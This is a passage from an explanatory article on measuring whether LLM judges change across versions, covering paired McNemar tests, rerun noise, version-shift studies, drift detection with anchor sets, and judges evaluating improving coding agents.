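A result like this is quite likely by chance, so it is weak evidence of a decline. The factor of 2 allows for an equally large change in the other direction. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) omits the factor because it tests only for declines. Omitting it here would give 0.07.

Pairing makes the comparison much more precise. If the team treated the two accuracies as results from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 1.9 percentage points instead of 0.8. Kübler and colleagues used the paired test on a quantised version of Llama-3.1 8B. Its accuracy over several benchmarks was only 0.79 points lower than the original's, but the p-value was about 0.00002.

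The result for the judge changes completely if all 12 newly wrong verdicts are in one scenario class, such as skipped identity checks, and none of the 5 newly right ones are:

p = 2 × (1/2)^12 ≈ 0.0005

If the team named ten classes beforehand and tested each, it can multiply this p-value by ten to correct for the number of tests. The result, 0.005, is strong evidence that the judge got worse on this class. The overall test missed the decline because improvements elsewhere partly offset it. If the team defined the class after seeing where the 12 errors fell, multiplying by ten is not enough, because the team could have defined the class in many other ways.

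The test needs enough cases in each class. With ten classes, at least nine verdicts within a class must change in the same direction for a corrected p-value below 0.05. A class with eight cases couldn't reach that level even if the new judge got all of them wrong.

Violations and sound cases also need separate tests. A more lenient judge might miss 12 more violations and raise 12 fewer false alarms, so an overall comparison would show no difference even though recall had fallen.

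Kübler and colleagues recommend removing cases whose results are unlikely to change, since they add cost but no information about the difference between versions. On one benchmark, this cut the number of cases by almost half while keeping most of those whose results changed. Removing such cases is risky when testing a judge, because an upgrade can make it fail on a kind of case that every earlier version got right.

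*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports 18 paired tests between neighbouring versions of a judge, with the same upgrade tested on more than one dataset. Only two differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both came from replacing a very small Qwen3 model with a larger one, on two datasets. The tests compared overall accuracy, so they could have missed a loss of accuracy in one class.

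In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama rated the relevance of search results using a fixed prompt. Newer versions were not consistently better. The paper counts a regression whenever an earlier version gave exactly the right label and a later one did not. That count is useful for finding cases to read, but it would be above zero for almost any unchanged judge run twice.

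### The noise floor

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how many verdicts change when the judge stays the same. Four judges ran ten times on identical material, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. On Arena-Hard, each judge compared ten models' answers to 500 prompts with a fixed reference answer for each prompt, making 5,000 comparisons per run.

| Judge | Chance that two runs disagree on a comparison |
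|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% |

On another benchmark, the rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 9.7%. The instability was concentrated in a minority of cases. Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and two runs disagreed about 40% of the time on those comparisons. Ayyagari suggests that rounding differences on busy servers are one cause, but did not test this. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

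If a pass-or-flag judge changes 5% of its verdicts when rerun, rerunning 500 cases would change about 25 verdicts, and on average half of those would go from right to wrong. An unchanged judge would therefore produce about 12 newly wrong verdicts. McNemar's test already allows for this noise, because changes in either direction are equally likely between two runs of the same judge. They are no longer equally likely if the team chose the cases because the old judge got them right, since every random change is then a new error.

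For other measures, a team also needs to know how much the results vary by chance, which it can estimate by running the old judge twice. As judges on Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 ranked about 5 of 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Two runs of the same version differed on about two pairs on average, but the two most different runs of the noisiest judge differed on about seven. A team with only one run of each version could not have distinguished the effect of the upgrade from noise.

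### How much versions differ

Some upgrades change far more than this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They ran each version twice to find out how much of the change in scores came from the upgrade.

| Upgrade | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Part beyond rerun noise, in points |
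|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 37% | 12 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 | 39% | 35 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 59% | 14 |

The average score is a poor guide to how a judge has changed. Gemma's average barely moved, but the new version scored weak proposals much lower and strong proposals higher than the old one did. It also separated sound proposals from flawed ones far better, so this upgrade may well have been an improvement, even though it reordered the proposals more than any other upgrade did after accounting for noise.

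Mistral's change was a real failure. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote explanations specific to each proposal, and the defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so a person reading the explanations would have noticed nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The same version's scores did not cluster this way on a set of code reviews, so teams have to test a new judge on their own material and with their own prompt.

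Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls on cases with known quality before a new version goes into use. It asks three questions in order:

1. Has the judge stopped distinguishing good cases from bad ones? If so, do not use it.
2. Has the order of the cases changed more than it does between two runs of one version? If so, score everything again with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. Have all the scores simply moved up or down? If so, recalibrate.

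They set the thresholds after seeing some of the results, then tried them unchanged on an upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The test correctly identified a general shift towards strictness but underestimated its size, at 0.45 standard deviations compared with 0.73 on a larger set of proposals.

The largest shifts come from a study of conference reviewing. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before it had announced its decisions. Models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as acceptance. In a test registered in advance, two pairs of versions reviewed randomly chosen papers:

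| Upgrade | Papers | Accepted by the earlier version | Accepted by the later version | Newly rejected | Newly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% | 95 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% | 32 | 0 |

Noise cannot explain these results, because when Guo reran the four models on a separate set of 24 papers, only one to five papers per model crossed the line between accept and reject. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help, and the two Opus versions still differed by 79 points.

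Part of the shift came from the reviews themselves. Guo removed the scores from both versions' critiques and had each version rate all of them. Replacing the earlier Opus critiques with the later ones lowered acceptance by an average of 35 points across the two raters.

None of this shows that the later versions are worse judges. In two related samples, human reviewers gave about 30% of the papers a 3 or 4, so the earlier versions were probably too lenient and the later ones too strict. The two Opus versions also ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers. When Guo had each version accept the top 30% by its own ranking, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when each used its raw ratings. Nobody can test whether either version better predicts the conference's decisions until the conference announces them on 16 December 2026.

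### Changing a judge on purpose

MagicSchool changed its judges because they raised too many false alarms. Over six months, the judges had reported about 140,000 failures, and a second LLM judge failed to confirm 94% of them. Rohlfs and colleagues revised 21 judges, each checking for one kind of failure, such as a mathematical error or unsafe advice to a student. They chose the best model for each judge and made most of the rubrics less strict. They also had many of the judges review a response up to five times and flag it only if every run found a failure.

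On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88. People and fixed rules had confirmed 24 of the earlier flags as real failures, and people confirmed 43 of the later ones. False alarms fell by 99%, and precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. The team had refined the judges on these same cases, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

A judge can also cut false alarms by flagging almost nothing. To guard against this, the team wrote 570 examples of severe failures, 12 to 79 per judge. The revised judges caught all of them, while the old ones had caught 73% to 100%, depending on the judge. The team also used the set to reject at least one bad change, a draft rubric for student safety that passed a response that ignored a student's distress and answered only the academic question.

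Checking that a changed judge still catches all 570 failures is necessary, but it shows little about how the judge handles less obvious ones. The team dropped every borderline case and every case on which people and LLM judges disagreed, so the set contains only failures that LLMs had already recognised. The team also used the set to choose between versions, and accepted only versions that caught every failure of the most serious kinds. Even without this selection, catching 12 out of 12 would put the lower bound for recall at only 73.5%.

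Requiring unanimous flags is most likely to hurt recall on the cases the team left out. If each run has a 70% chance of flagging a moderate failure and the runs are independent, three runs will all flag it 34% of the time and five runs only 17%. The system records split verdicts separately at a lower priority. Rohlfs and colleagues consider this reasonable for a queue that analysts read later, but not for a judge that blocks harmful content in real time. Checking a random sample of the cases that the old judges flagged and the new ones pass would show how many real failures the new judges have stopped flagging.

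### Comparing with a version chosen on the same cases

Many teams have only one labelled set and have already used it to choose the current judge from several candidates, so the judge's score on that set probably includes some luck. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) examines what happens when a team later tests an update on the same cases. It studies models that inflect words or classify bank customers' messages, but the argument also applies to judges with right-or-wrong verdicts.

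measured gain = update's score − current version's score

Testing an update on the cases used to choose the current version tends to understate the update's gain, because the current version was chosen partly for its luck on those cases. In one set of experiments, the chosen version scored 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points too high on its 256 selection cases. The update shared some of that luck, because related models tend to succeed on the same cases, so its measured gain was too low by a smaller amount, 1.1 to 1.8 points on average.

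This bias makes it harder for a useless update to pass. Chen and Li prove that an update no better than the current version has at most a 5% chance of passing a one-sided McNemar's test on the reused cases. The proof assumes that the cases are independent and random, that the current version was chosen because it scored highest on them, and that the team fixed the recipe for the update before seeing those scores.

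Reusing old cases also saves model runs, because the current version's results already exist. With 256 new runs, a team gets 256 pairs from old cases but only 128 from new ones, because both versions have to run on each new case. In one experiment with 24 helpful and 24 harmful updates, the reuse method accepted 22 of the helpful updates, and a test on new cases with the same number of runs accepted 21. Neither accepted any harmful ones. In the other main experiment, the test on new cases did slightly better, so reuse has no clear advantage in accuracy.

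The same bias misleads a team looking for a decline. A shortfall of 1.4 points on 500 cases is seven cases, the entire net loss in the earlier example, where 12 verdicts became wrong and 5 became right. If the team chose the old judge for its score on those 500 cases, it should confirm an apparent decline on new cases before rejecting the update.

The guarantee no longer applies if someone writes the update after reading the current version's errors on the same cases, as people usually do when they revise a judge's prompt. The update may then look better than it is.

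### Detecting an unannounced change

A paired test works when a team knows something has changed. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) addresses the case where a product's scores start to fall and nobody knows whether the product or the judge is the cause.

The solution relies on an anchor set: fixed outputs with fixed human labels that the current judge keeps rescoring. A change in the product can't affect these outputs, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed. In the main experiments, the set had 200 anchors, and the judge rescored a random one for every five product outputs.

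A program measures the gap between each new score and the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no gap. It compares this with the average gap at the start. To allow for checks at any time, it keeps an imaginary betting account that starts with a balance of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter:

new balance = old balance × [1 + stake × (starting gap − current gap)]

The program sets each stake using only earlier results. With a starting gap of 0.5 and a stake of 0.8, a current gap of 0.4 multiplies the balance by 1.08, and a gap of 0.6 multiplies it by 0.92. If the judge has not changed, gains and losses cancel out on average. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 then guarantees that the balance has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how often anyone checks it.

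Each scoring criterion has one account for a stricter judge and one for a more lenient judge. With five criteria there are ten accounts, so raising an alarm when any of them reaches 100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%.

Similar accounts watch for falling scores in the product. The system then decides what to blame:

- If neither alarm goes off, it reports no change.
- If only the anchor alarm goes off, or it comes before the product alarm or within a set waiting period after it, the system blames the judge.
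- If the product alarm goes off and the anchors stay quiet through the waiting period, it blames the product.

The waiting period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores and may set off the product alarm first. If both the product and the judge have become worse, the system reports only the judge as the cause, since a changed judge's scores aren't reliable evidence about the product.

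Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs in which something changed after the first 300. In one test, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a dataset of assistant responses, the system attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs, typically about 500 outputs after the switch. Another table in the paper gives a detection rate of 97%, so two of the 60 alarms probably came before the switch. On a dataset of summaries, the system detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 outputs, detection fell to 7% on both datasets.

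The system never attributed the effect of this switch to the product, but that was partly guaranteed, because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. A harder test used the same judge with a stricter prompt. With a waiting period of 50 outputs, the system wrongly attributed the prompt's effect to the product in 29 of 120 runs on the assistant responses. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, it made this error in 10 of the 120 runs.

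Yitao Li also tried what the paper describes as the usual industry practice, repeating a z-test at the 5% level after every new anchor score. This raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting accounts. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, and those chances add up over hundreds of tests.

Averaging over topics can hide a decline in one of them. When the product became slightly worse in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the outputs. Tracking each topic separately revealed the decline at the same sampling rates.

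The anchor accounts pool all topics, so they are weak at detecting a change in the judge that affects only one scenario class. Suppose 10 of the 200 anchors involve skipped identity checks and the judge's scores on those shift by 0.5. The average over all anchors then moves by only 0.025, about a third of the largest shift in the Gemini switch. The judge would also rescore an anchor from this group only about once every 100 outputs. Separate accounts for each class would help, but they need more anchors and a higher alarm threshold. A less demanding option is to rerun the whole anchor set at regular intervals and apply McNemar's test to each class that the team named in advance.

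### When the judged systems change

Anchors cannot reveal a problem that arises only with new outputs. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) kept the judges fixed and changed the agents. Three judges assessed 20 pairs of successive coding agents on 250 software problems, and the projects' own tests supplied the reference labels. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's error rates differed detectably between the two agents in a way that affected the comparison. In eight combinations, the judge's verdicts indicated a clear improvement that the test results could not confirm.

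The judges wrongly accepted more failed solutions from more capable agents. The same pattern appeared with eight versions of another coding agent on the same problems. A better agent's failures may be harder to recognise. If so, an unchanged judge will tend to miss more of them as agents improve.

Correcting a new agent's results with error rates measured on the old agent raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The shared calibration that Fiedler tested also made comparisons worse. Jiapeng Li instead recommends labelling the same tasks for both agents. Adding the judge's verdicts to those labels narrowed the confidence interval by only 5% with 80 labelled tasks.
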